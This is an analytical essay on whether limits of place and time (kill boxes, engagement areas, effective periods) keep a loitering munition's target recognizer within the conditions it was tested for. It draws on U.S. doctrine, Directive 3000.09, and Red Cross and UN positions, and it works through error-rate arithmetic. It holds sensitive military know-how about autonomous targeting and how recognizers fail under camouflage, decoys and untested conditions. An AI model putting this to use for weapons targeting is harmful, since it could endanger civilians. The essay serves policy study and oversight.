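# Do limits of place and time keep an autonomous weapon's target recognizer within its tested conditions?

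## What do kill boxes, engagement areas and time limits control, and what is a target recognizer tested for?

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose a division headquarters clears one to attack armored vehicles inside a single map cell, about 9 km by 7 km, from 14:00 to 16:00 on 8 August. Nobody will watch its video feed or approve the individual attack. Onboard software compares the sensor data with what it learned about armored vehicles in training, and the munition dives if the match is good enough.

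That makes it an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. The U.S. Department of Defense defines the term in much the same way in its directive, which also requires limits of time and area for such weapons. The recognizer is the software that determines from sensor data whether an object belongs to a target class.

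Before launch, headquarters staff limited where and when this munition could operate. The engineers who tested its recognizer vouched for its error rate only on certain vehicles, seen from certain angles, against certain kinds of ground. Whether the staff's limits keep the munition within those tested conditions depends on what each group was trying to control, and armies developed their measures of place and time for reasons unrelated to recognizers.

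### What the measures are for

A control measure is a line, area or period that a commander sets in an order to direct or restrict movement or fire. Commanders need such measures because artillery shells, aircraft and ground units pass through the same space. Without them, every attack would require calls to the commander responsible for the ground and to anyone flying above it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), the general U.S. doctrine on the subject, divides measures for fire into permissive ones, which speed up attacks by removing the need for some of those calls, and restrictive ones, which protect friendly forces.

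A kill box is a three-dimensional area in which forces may fire with reduced coordination while the measure is in effect. Pilots need not coordinate each attack with the commander who established the box, and they need no terminal attack control, the procedure in which a trained controller clears each weapon release. Aircraft and ground units not involved in the attack stay out. The U.S. Army's *Fire Support* (2011), a field manual the Army has since replaced, distinguishes blue and purple kill boxes. A blue kill box permits fire from the air at surface targets and typically extends from the ground up to a maximum altitude. A purple kill box also lets artillery fire into the area, typically by setting a minimum and a maximum altitude for the box so that shells pass below the minimum or above the maximum.

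Historically, kill boxes were mostly used to control air traffic. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces them to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany drew up a grid for quick control of airspace and used it to coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008), the boxes served primarily to keep aircraft out of each other's way while they hunted ground forces far beyond the front. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, every cell of the grid was called a "kill box", whether or not anyone meant to attack there, and a controller might send a pilot to one to refuel. In 2005 the services clarified that a kill box was a measure for fires, with two colors for its two types, and that aircraft were to go to one only to attack.

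Forces must still decide what to shoot at inside a kill box. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the kill box "a measure, not a mission" and say it does not authorize indiscriminate fire. The rules of engagement and the law of war apply inside it as they do outside, and forces must identify the intended target before they release a weapon. The crew of an aircraft can do this, but a loitering munition's recognizer has to do it alone. A commander who sends such a munition into a kill box therefore does without both the controller and the crew, whose judgment made it tolerable to attack without a controller.

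An engagement area is ground where a commander plans to trap and destroy an enemy force with massed weapons, usually in defense. The U.S. Army's *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024) lists building one among a platoon's tasks. The leaders work out the enemy's likely avenues of approach and where to kill him, position their weapons accordingly, and then fit in obstacles and artillery fire, so that all the fire arrives together. One way to coordinate the fire is with a trigger line, a recognizable line on the ground that crosses the engagement area. The commander opens fire when the enemy reaches it. The line's position allows for delay. If vehicles move at 20 km/h and shells land three minutes after the call for fire, the line must lie a kilometer short of where the shells should fall.

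A no-fire area, by contrast, prohibits fires and their effects within its borders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow two exceptions. The headquarters that established the area may approve a particular mission into it, and a commander whose troops are attacked by an enemy inside it may respond with the minimum force needed to protect them. A unit of any size may establish a no-fire area. The area can lie inside a kill box, in which case the U.S. Army gives the no-fire area priority. This measure comes closest of those discussed here to protecting civilians, since the Army counts noncombatants and facilities among the things that restrictive measures safeguard. But staff can draw a no-fire area only around something they know about, so it can protect a hospital on the no-strike list (the register of protected places and objects) but not a bus that happens to drive through the cell.

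All of these measures can have an effective period, with start and end times that military staffs write as date-time groups. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's sample drawings, a free-fire area (a zone into which any weapon may fire without further coordination) is marked 080800-081600ZAUG, which means from 08:00 to 16:00 on 8 August in universal time. A restricted area in the same drawing runs for two days, and a no-fire area has a start time but no end time. The times can change after the order is issued. Fillman and DeFore note that in the opening phase of large operations, the airspace control order, which publishes such measures to everyone who flies, may have changed as often as twelve times a day. Its readers need the times as well as the borders because an aircraft that is safe at 15:55 may be in the path of artillery at 16:05.

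### What information a kill box contains

The public doctrine is quite specific about what goes on the map. According to the U.S. Army, the drawing of a kill box consists of

- the borders of the area,
- the letters BKB or PKB, for blue or purple,
- the headquarters that established it,
- the altitudes it affects,
- the date-time groups between which it is in force, or the words "on order".

For the loitering munition, the entries for the box would be one cell reference, "BKB", the name of the division, a maximum altitude and 081400-081600ZAUG. There is no entry for the kind of ground in the cell, for cloud or rain, for the angle from which the sensor will look down, or for the vehicles the recognizer has seen before.

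A commander can still add conditions for a sensor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have staffs publish the type of kill box, its times, its duration "and other attributes", which could include such conditions. The detailed manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), may go further, but its distribution is restricted, so what is publicly known rests on general doctrine and older manuals. The basic definition does not include conditions for a sensor, and a kill box is complete without them.

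Adding an entry may also be hard, because the staff's software sends these measures in a fixed message format. Fillman and DeFore describe a case in which doctrine changed but the format did not. The system that produces the airspace control order was limited to a format based on 2003 doctrine, so it never had the code for the new kind of kill box. The 2014 and 2018 editions of the manual contained instructions that units could not carry out on their own equipment, and nobody noticed until 2020. A test in 2021 produced a version that the existing systems could transmit, but staffs still have to track by hand which boxes are active. An entry for permitted ground cover, for example, would have to work with the same software and message format.

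### The grid and its scale

Planners normally take the borders of a kill box from a grid called the Global Area Reference System (GARS), though they may also follow terrain features, use coordinates, or draw a radius around a point. According to Nault's *NGA Introduces Global Area Reference System*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the U.S. military's mapping agency, developed GARS in 2005 to replace several regional grids that did not fit together.

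GARS divides the globe into cells of 30 minutes of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude, a minute being a sixtieth of a degree. Each cell has four quadrants of 15 minutes, and each quadrant has nine squares of 5 minutes, numbered like the keys of a telephone. Seven characters identify each square. In 006AG39, for instance, 006 is the column, AG the row, 3 the quadrant and 9 the square.

The cells get narrower toward the poles, where lines of longitude converge. At the equator, a 30-minute cell covers about 900 square nautical miles and a 5-minute square about 25. The area at any other latitude is the equatorial area times the cosine of that latitude. At 45 degrees, roughly the latitude of Milan or Minneapolis, a 30-minute cell measures about 56 by 39 km, or 2,180 km², and a 5-minute square about 9.3 by 6.6 km, or 61 km². The loitering munition in the opening example has one of these 5-minute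 squares to itself.

Sixty-one square kilometers is small for an air force. The smallest squares in the grid U.S. forces used in Iraq in 2003 measured 10 by 10 nautical miles, Neuenswander and colleagues report, which is four times the area of a 5-minute square at the equator. But 61 square kilometers is a lot of ground for a recognizer, since in settled country it can easily include several villages, woods, plowed fields, a stretch of highway and a scrapyard. The system of 5-minute squares exists to give different services and commands one short name for the same area. Its squares follow meridians and parallels regardless of terrain, and Nault says that the system is not optimized for defining natural terrain features and that nobody should use it for targeting.

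### How engineers test a recognizer

Engineers test a recognizer on images or other sensor records that people have already labeled with what each one shows. They keep these records out of the training data, then measure two rates. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the recognizer reports. The false alarm rate is the share of other objects that it wrongly reports as targets or, when the test uses images of whole landscapes, the number of such mistakes per square kilometer.

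In an invented test with 200 images of armored vehicles and 800 of other things, a recognizer that reports 180 of the vehicles and 8 of the other things as targets has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Both rates depend on the threshold, the score at which the software declares a target. If the engineers lower it, the recognizer will find more armored vehicles but also raise more false alarms, so either rate means little without the other. The rates are also subject to sampling error. With 8 false alarms in 800 images, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true false alarm rate is about 0.4 to 2 percent.

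The rates also don't give the probability that a particular alarm is correct. Suppose the same recognizer looks at 10,000 objects in the field, of which 100 are armored vehicles. It reports 90 of the 100 and, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, 99 of the other 9,900. More than half of its alarms are wrong, although it performs as it did in the test. If the weapon attacks one of these 99 objects, and the object is not a lawful, intended target, that is a false engagement. How often this happens depends on what else is in the area as well as on the software.

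Much of the vocabulary for such tests comes from radar, although many loitering munitions carry cameras. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path into a detailed image, and it works at night and through cloud. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, credit the classical three-stage design of a recognizer for such images to Lincoln Laboratory, a U.S. defense research center, in 1993. The software first discards areas that obviously contain no target. In the remaining areas, it then separates real targets from clutter, which is everything else in the sensor's view, including terrain, buildings and other vehicles. Finally, it identifies the type of target. The first stage may wrongly discard a tank under trees, the second may accept a farm shed as a target, and the third may mistake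 a truck for a rocket launcher.

The resulting figures describe the recognizer's performance only under particular operating conditions, the states of target, sensor and environment that affect it. Target conditions include the vehicle's type and variant, the direction it faces, and whether the crew has turned the turret or hung equipment on the hull. Sensor conditions include resolution, wavelength and depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the sensor views the ground. Environmental conditions include the background, objects that hide part of the target, weather and, for a camera, light. An enemy can interfere with all three. Zhou and colleagues include adversarial perturbations (small changes made deliberately to fool the software) and electronic jamming among the things a robust recognizer must withstand.

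### Standard and extended operating conditions

Sorting tests by operating conditions became common with MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a program that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the U.S. Air Force ran in the 1990s. Its teams collected radar images of tanks, personnel carriers and other military vehicles from all sides, and released part of the collection to researchers. The terms "standard operating conditions" and "extended operating conditions" came with the program. Under standard operating conditions, the test images closely resemble the training images. In the experiment that later researchers repeated most often, the training images have a depression angle of 17 degrees and the test images one of 15, with the same types of vehicle in much the same state. Under extended operating conditions, the test images differ substantially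 from the training images, for example because the sensor looks down more steeply, the turret points another way, or the tank is a variant absent from the training images.

The second category exists because no program can collect images of a vehicle in every condition. Ten types of vehicle, each at 72 headings, five depression angles, eight turret positions, four sets of fitted equipment and five backgrounds, give 576,000 combinations, without counting weather, concealment or damage. The MSTAR researchers hoped to get around this by computing what a vehicle should look like to the radar from a model of its shape. A survey by Zhou and colleagues lists a 1996 paper on the program's extended operating conditions that emphasizes this model-driven approach. Later recognizers learn from examples instead, and their abilities have changed a great deal, but unseen conditions remain a problem. The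 survey lists generalization to new imaging conditions among the requirements for a recognizer, and describes deployment in real operational environments as challenging.

Whether a condition is "standard" or "extended" depends on the recognizer's training data, so an extended condition is not necessarily a difficult one. A steep view of a tank is extended for a recognizer trained only on shallow views, and standard for one trained on both. The more useful concept for a commander is validity conditions, which are specific to one recognizer. They are the range of operating conditions in which the engineers know that the measured error rates apply. Engineers can widen that range by testing under extended conditions and reporting the results. Outside it, the recognizer may do worse, or just as well, but the 1 percent in the test report can't be used to predict its error rate because nobody has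 measured its performance there.

### Coordinates and conditions

Setting the order for the loitering munition beside the headings of a test report gives the following.

| Operating conditions | Examples from a test report | What the order states |
|---|---|---|
| Target | type and variant, heading, turret position, added equipment, camouflage | "armored vehicles" |
| Sensor | depression angle, distance, resolution, wavelength | a maximum altitude |
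| Environment | ground cover, buildings, other vehicles, light, weather, jamming | one 5-minute square, two hours |

The entries on the right have some effect on those in the middle. An altitude limit narrows the angles from which the munition can view a vehicle at a given distance, and a map square contains only some kinds of ground. But the staff officer drafts the order using a cell reference, an altitude and two times, while the engineer's report gives a false alarm rate for, perhaps, tanks in the open on dry grass. Relating the two requires knowing what ground, traffic and weather the square will contain between 14:00 and 16:00 on 8 August, and neither document includes that information.

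## Why do rules on autonomous weapons rely on limits of place and time?

A staff officer who limits a loitering munition to one map square and two hours is following policy as well as habit. Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, has included a time limit since 2012 and an area limit since 2023. Diplomats have discussed similar limits at the United Nations for years. Some of the reasons given for these limits depend on the recognizer working within its validity conditions, while others apply even if it is far outside them.

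### The wording of 2012 and 2023

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), sets a limit only on time. Testing, training and doctrine must ensure that a weapon completes its engagements in a period "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek input from a human operator before continuing. The department updated titles and references in the directive in 2017 but did not change this rule.

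The next version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to the limits covered by the duty to stop or ask. The kind of weapon at issue is the same, because the new definition of an autonomous weapon only drops the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, reads the new paragraph as barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, also points out that the last phrase leaves room for other kinds of constraints. But in 2012 the testing, training and doctrine had to "ensure" that weapons kept to their limits, while in 2023 they had to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons would do so, which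 Scharre calls a softer requirement.

The ban that Scharre describes is also narrow, because the directive sets no maximum area or duration. The limits are whatever the commander and the operator intend, whether that is one map square for two hours or a whole province for a week.

### The duty to stop or ask

Suppose that at 15:58 the loitering munition's recognizer classifies an object as an armored vehicle, and the munition needs three minutes to reach it. It would strike at 16:01, a minute after its time limit. Under the directive, it must either abandon the attack or get further input from an operator. The same applies if the vehicle leaves the square while the munition is approaching.

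When the munition reaches the limit, an operator decides whether it may continue. This is sensible if the commander's knowledge covers only the square and the two hours, because beyond them the munition would otherwise be acting on an order that nobody had thought through for that place and time.

The 2012 text required the weapon to "seek" the operator's input, while the 2023 text requires it to "obtain" that input. This small change could matter when a munition sends a request over a jammed radio link, because it has then sought input without obtaining any. Read literally, the 2023 text would require it to break off, whereas the 2012 text is less clear about what happens when nobody answers. The drafters may not have intended a difference, but a weapon that nobody is watching is likely enough to lose its link that the point is worth settling.

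### Testing requirements in the directive

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive also addresses tested conditions directly. It requires weapons to function as anticipated in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI capabilities should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and undergo testing within those uses. Defined uses are close to validity conditions, but a defined use ("attack armored vehicles") can be much broader than the conditions of a test ("tanks in the open on dry grass").

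Two further provisions concern changes of environment. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Since 2023, a modified version of an approved weapon has needed new approval if its intended operational environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Scharre considers this addition particularly consequential. The department must also monitor weapons for changes in design or environment that require more testing. Scharre connects this provision with the brittleness of AI systems, their tendency to fail in circumstances they were not built for.

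These provisions apply to a type of weapon over months or years. If the Army wanted to adapt a munition approved for desert warfare to the forests of northern Europe, the change of environment could trigger a new review. But three senior officials will not meet for a new review just because the square for 8 August contains a scrapyard and the square for 7 August did not. The commander and staff have to notice a difference that small. The Department of Defense's 2012 text required the heads of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run U.S. operations around the world, to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their testing. A commander can comply only if the test results reach the people who write the orders, in a form they can compare with a map.

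### The overdue revision

The 2023 directive was due for replacement by 3 September 2026. President Trump's 5 June memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle.

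No revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* gives January 2023 as the date of the last update. The Pentagon could have approved a newer version without publishing it, as it did with related doctrine in April 2026, when it approved new principles for choosing targets. The public learned of those principles in June from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. According to the report, the new doctrine includes the possibility that the speed of future warfare will require "completely autonomous systems", and the only public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018.

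The memorandum contains nothing about limits of place or time, so the Pentagon could keep the 2023 paragraph, expand it or drop it. The new text must be consistent with the memorandum's policy, parts of which may be hard to reconcile with each other. The White House wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also wants AI systems to be reliable, which it defines as performing as required under given conditions, and robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". To meet the second definition, engineers would have to test recognizers well beyond the conditions they expect. If the recognizers did well, commanders would depend less on orders that keep them within a narrow range of conditions.

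Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking U.S. troops, and warned that adversaries might provoke such attacks by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Other commentators focus on definitions. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. CSIS would go further and treat a whole kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon would then have to specify what a limit of place applies to, because some of the system's software might run on a server thousands of kilometers from the kill box.

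The Pentagon is preparing to use many more uncrewed systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for them is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its staff will need to know whether the area limit still applies.

### The Red Cross and the United Nations

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of war, published its position on autonomous weapons in May 2021. It wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those designed or used in such a way that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. For all others, it recommends a combination of limits on the types of target, on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use the weapons, for example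 only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off.

The Red Cross lists the absence of civilians separately from geographical scope, so it evidently does not assume that a boundary will keep civilians out. Nor does a boundary remove the legal protection of civilians inside it. The Red Cross's prohibition of unpredictable weapons also covers how forces use a weapon. A munition may be predictable over dry grass, where engineers have measured its error rates, but unpredictable over a town, where they have not. When a recognizer is outside its validity conditions, this prohibition is arguably more relevant than the limits on duration and area.

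The UN negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its members set up a group of governmental experts to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and should train and instruct its operators. The draft text the group has developed since then keeps these limits as part of what it calls context-appropriate human judgment and control.

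At a review conference in November 2026, the treaty's members gave the group two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a limit it opposes. For now, the draft is evidence of what governments are prepared to discuss, and it places no new obligation on commanders.

### Judging a specific attack

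One reason the Red Cross position gives for its limits is that they help people exercise judgment and control in relation to a specific attack. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes made this argument earlier in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper for Article 36, a British organization that campaigns on weapons. The law of war, they argue, requires people to make legal judgments about individual attacks. Before an attack, a commander must consider whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and what precautions are feasible. A commander who activates a weapon for a whole region and a month cannot do this meaningfully, because nobody can describe the attacks yet. Roff and Moyes worry that armies would call the whole operation one attack, and that people would exercise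 less judgment as the meaning of "attack" expanded.

A limit of place and time clearly helps with the loitering munition, because the staff can find out which villages lie in the square, where the hospital is, and what an enemy tank company is doing there. They can then decide whether destroying part of that company is worth the risk. None of this depends on how well the recognizer works.

The estimate of harm to civilians depends on how often the recognizer makes mistakes in the area of the attack. Suppose the staff expect 200 trucks and buses on the highway between 14:00 and 16:00. If the recognizer has a false alarm rate of 1 percent for such vehicles and sees each of them once, they should expect about two false alarms, and the first could be enough to send the munition into a bus. But if the engineers measured that rate on dry grass and the highway runs through a town, the true rate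 might be half a percent or 10 percent, which would mean an expected one or 20 false alarms. The commander has a well-defined attack to judge, but doesn't know the false alarm rate needed to judge it. On this argument, limits of place and time are necessary, but they are sufficient only if somebody also knows how the recognizer performs within them.

The argument also doesn't establish how tightly a commander must limit place and time. The Red Cross, Roff and Moyes, and the UN group all leave this open, with good reason, because an hour over empty desert may be easier to judge than five minutes over a city.

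### Less time for circumstances to change

Maya Brehm wrote *Defending the Boundary* in 2017 for the Geneva Academy, a research institute for the law of war and human rights. She argues that the people responsible for an attack have to limit it in time and space so that they can recognize changing circumstances and adjust. She bases this on their duty to cancel or suspend an attack if they learn that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

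Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs the square at 13:30 and finds no civilian traffic on its northern road. When the munition arrives at 14:00, the photographs are half an hour old. By 15:55 they are almost two and a half hours old, and a column of refugees may have reached the road. An order that ended at 14:30 would leave much less time for such a change. The shorter period limits how outdated the commander's information can become, regardless of the recognizer.

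A short time limit also helps preserve the recognizer's operating conditions, whether they were good or bad at the start. If the square was full of farm machinery at 14:00 that the recognizer had never encountered, it will probably still be full of it at 14:30. The limit therefore helps keep the recognizer within its validity conditions only if somebody compared the square with the test report before launch, because it helps that comparison stay accurate.

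A shorter period directly reduces the opportunity for conditions to change, while a smaller area does so only indirectly, because it contains less that can change and a single drone may be able to watch all of it.

### Fewer errors

The third argument rests on the premise that users will never entirely foresee what an autonomous weapon will do. Vincent Boulanin and colleagues make it in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross published in 2020. They propose controls, including limits of place and time, that reduce this unpredictability or compensate for it, especially by lowering the risk to civilians. A munition that searches a smaller area for a shorter time will generally come across fewer objects, so it has fewer chances to attack the wrong one.

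Unlike the other two arguments, this one doesn't depend on a working recognizer or good information about the area. Fewer encounters generally mean fewer errors, whatever the error rate. But the commander learns only that a smaller area is safer than a larger one. To decide whether it is safe enough, he has to estimate how many errors remain, which requires an error rate that applies to the conditions in that area.

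Limits of place and time are still useful when a recognizer is outside its validity conditions, because the commander's information is more recent and errors are likely to be fewer than without them. The argument from legal judgment is weakened most. This is a problem because the Red Cross states that argument in its position, and it best explains why lawyers care about such limits.

### Place and time beside other constraints

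None of these proposals relies on limits of place and time alone. The directive mentions environmental and operational constraints in the same sentence as those limits, and it has separate requirements for testing. The Red Cross adds limits on targets and situations, as well as human supervision. Boulanin and colleagues divide their controls into three groups, covering the weapon's parameters, the environment, and the interaction between people and the weapon. Only the first group includes limits on the area and duration of an attack. These sources therefore shouldn't be read as claiming that a kill box keeps a recognizer within its tested conditions.

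The reply is correct about the texts, but the constraints in them are not equally easy to apply. The phrase "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" identifies no particular constraint and leaves open who decides what is relevant. A staff officer can use the standard kill box format to limit an attack to one square and two hours, but would have to specify in his own words that the attack is limited to dry grass.

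The duty to stop or ask is also harder to carry out for some limits than for others. A munition can check the time with a clock and its position with a navigation receiver, although an enemy may jam the receiver or feed it false signals. To obey a limit on ground cover, it would need software that distinguishes dry grass from stubble or gravel, and that software would also work reliably only under certain conditions. If a munition cannot detect that it has left the permitted conditions, leaving them will not trigger it to stop or ask. The staff could instead check the ground before launch and choose a suitable square, which may be enough to satisfy the directive, but the munition would then not respond if the conditions turned out to be different.

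Limits of place and time are therefore likely to serve as a proxy for keeping the target recognizer within its tested conditions, because they are easier to state or enforce. The directive doesn't require this substitution, and a careful commander could avoid it. Public documents don't show how often U.S. staffs have added an environmental constraint to an order for an autonomous weapon, or whether any weapon has ever broken off an attack because of one.

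## When does a limit of place or time keep a tested condition true?

Suppose four-fifths of the loitering munition's map square is dry grass, the ground on which the engineers tested its recognizer, and the rest is farmyards and the edges of woods. Whether the recognizer will perform roughly as it did in the test still depends on where in the square the vehicles are.

### Counting objects instead of ground

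Let q be the share of the objects the munition meets in the area and period whose operating conditions lie within the tested range. If accuracy is the share of objects that the recognizer classifies correctly, then

expected accuracy = q × (accuracy inside the range) + (1 − q) × (accuracy outside it).

Suppose, for illustration, that the recognizer is 95 percent accurate inside the range and 40 percent accurate outside it. If the staff use the grass's share of the ground as q, they expect an accuracy of 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40, or 84 percent. But if 70 percent of the vehicles stand in the other fifth of the square, q is only 30 percent, and the expected accuracy is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40, or 56.5 percent. The recognizer would then misclassify about 44 of every 100 vehicles, instead of the 16 the staff expected.

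The staff's mistake was to measure area, because the recognizer classifies objects. It could make ten errors in a farmyard with ten trucks, but it has nothing to classify in several square kilometers of empty grass. Area would be the right measure if vehicles were spread evenly across the square. It is also reasonable for errors caused by the terrain, such as mistaking boulders for tanks, which is why engineers sometimes count false alarms per square kilometer.

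Vehicles are rarely spread evenly, because drivers need firm ground and crews under threat look for cover. Military planning software already assumes that an enemy is more likely to be in some places than others, although this is a modeling choice and not based on counts of real vehicles in the three papers cited here. The route planner for uncrewed ground vehicles in *ARGUS* (2025) divides the terrain into cells as small as 25 meters across and gives each a probability of containing a threat, based on terrain and enemy doctrine. *A Hospitability Map Approach for Estimating a Mobile Targets Location* uses terrain to predict where a target has gone since a sensor last saw it. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) starts from a template of enemy positions and shifts them to fit the actual ground.

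The formula is a simple case of a standard method in software reliability. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide all possible inputs into small cells and estimate how often the classifier errs in each. They then weight each cell's error rate by the probability that the next input in use will fall there. Engineers call these probabilities the operational profile. The example has only two cells, inside and outside the tested range, so the error rate is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 60 = 43.5 percent, which matches the accuracy of 56.5 percent.

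More cells would give a better estimate, but the number needed quickly becomes impractical. Zhao and colleagues needed 62,500 cells for a toy problem whose inputs were points on a square, and a camera image has far more than two dimensions. A staff officer with an afternoon to write an order could probably make only a rough division into cells.

The rough division leaves out differences in accuracy within the tested range. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A test with 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94 percent, and a test with the numbers reversed gives 86 percent. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, accuracy is 90.7 percent. Both tests included both animals, so q is 1 in every case, but neither test result is right for Germany.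 Similarly, a recognizer tested mostly on tanks in the open could be less accurate than its test result if the square contains mostly tanks behind walls, even if the test included some of those.

### What q does not settle

The staff need two values of q, because the detection rate depends on the conditions of the real targets and the false alarm rate on those of everything else. Suppose the recognizer has been tested on dry grass but not on a highway through a town. If all the enemy tanks are on dry grass and all the buses are on such a highway, q is 1 for the tanks and 0 for the buses. The munition will find tanks as often as the test report suggests, but its false alarm rate for buses is unknown, which a single q for all objects would not show.

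A commander would also seldom have the example's 40 percent figure, since nobody knows the error rate outside the validity conditions. Without it, the formula still gives bounds on the recognizer's overall accuracy. If q is 30 percent, the accuracy could be anything from 28.5 percent, if the recognizer gets everything outside the range wrong, to 98.5 percent, if it gets everything there right. If q is 95 percent, the accuracy is between about 90 and 95 percent. The bounds are always 1 − q apart, so the test report is informative only when q is close to 1. A commander who insists on 90 percent accuracy, however badly the recognizer does outside the range, needs a q of about 95 percent.

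An object counts toward q only if all its conditions are within the tested range at once. Suppose 90 percent of the vehicles are on tested ground, 90 percent are at a tested viewing angle and 90 percent are in tested light. If the three conditions are unrelated, q is 73 percent. It could be as low as 70 percent if each failing vehicle fails on only one condition, or as high as 90 percent if the same vehicles fail on all three. An order that keeps two conditions within the range for every vehicle may therefore achieve little if a third is far outside it.

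### What determines a condition

A limit of place or time keeps a tested condition true if it ensures that all or nearly all objects fall within the tested range. Whether it can do this depends on what determines the condition, which may be the terrain, someone's enforcement, a process that people can forecast, the enemy, or something that nobody controls.

Terrain is the easiest condition to deal with, because the slopes, rivers and buildings inside a boundary will mostly still be there two hours later. The staff can treat a terrain condition as fixed if a survey or recent images cover the whole area, show the feature in the categories that the engineers used, and give no reason to expect it to change within the period. A topographic map may be too coarse for this. Weiss, of the U.S. Army Engineer Waterways Experiment Station, studied variations in elevation too small to appear on such a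 map and calculated the probability that a vehicle would meet a given slope or find cover.

The map alone determines q only when the entire square is within the tested range, because q is then 1 wherever the vehicles go. When only 80 percent of the square is within that range, q depends on where the drivers go, so the staff need a count of vehicles. The count may be too small to estimate q precisely. If a drone finds 20 vehicles, 6 of them on grass, the 95 percent confidence interval for q is about 12 to 54 percent, so with the accuracies above, the expected accuracy is between 47 and 70 percent. Vehicles also travel in groups, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 separate observations. Ground cover matters partly because recognizers may rely on the ground around a vehicle as well as on the vehicle itself, as Shaya (2026) found for radar images in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition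 Is the Vehicle?*

Other conditions hold only as long as someone enforces them. Soldiers can close a road, and a headquarters can order its own units to stay out of a kill box, but drawing a line on a map does neither. The evidence should show who is responsible for enforcement, whether the order has reached them, whether they can detect and stop a violation, and whether they can warn whoever controls the weapon in time. A record of how well similar units have obeyed similar orders under fire would also help. If the enforcement works, q is 1 for that condition, as it is for ground that lies entirely within the range.

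No one can control daylight or weather, but people can forecast them, so the commander picks the period to fit the forecast. The evidence is how often forecasts made that far ahead have been right for that place and season. The sun's position is practically certain, while a forecast of clear sky is only a probability. If the recognizer needs clear sky and the chance of it is 80 percent, the expected accuracy is again 84 percent. No actual mission will have that accuracy, because cloud, unlike a share of vehicles, affects every object the recognizer meets. It gets 95 percent right if the sky is clear and 40 percent right if it is cloudy. A commander who can look at the sky at 13:55 should do so, since the answer may change the decision to launch.

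The remaining conditions are those that nobody controls or can forecast well, such as smoke from a burning building, and those that the enemy controls, such as camouflage and decoys. A limit of place or time does not keep these within the tested range, because even in a short period the share of objects within that range may be low from the start. People can use past observations to forecast an uncontrolled condition if its cause stays the same. Such observations are much less useful against an enemy, who can change his behavior once he learns what the recognizer does badly. He also chooses where to park, so he can influence q even when the terrain is fixed.

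The same condition can fall into different cases depending on the circumstances. The level of traffic on a road is enforced if soldiers have closed the road, can be forecast if somebody has counted vehicles there at the same hour for weeks, and is otherwise uncontrolled. A staff officer who has no evidence that a condition is enforced or can be forecast should assume it is uncontrolled.

### Keeping friendly forces out

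An army can most likely enforce a limit of place on its own forces, because they take its orders and control measures exist partly to keep them away from fires. If no friendly vehicle enters the square, the recognizer never has to distinguish a friendly armored vehicle from an enemy one, which could matter a great deal if the engineers tested it without friendly vehicles.

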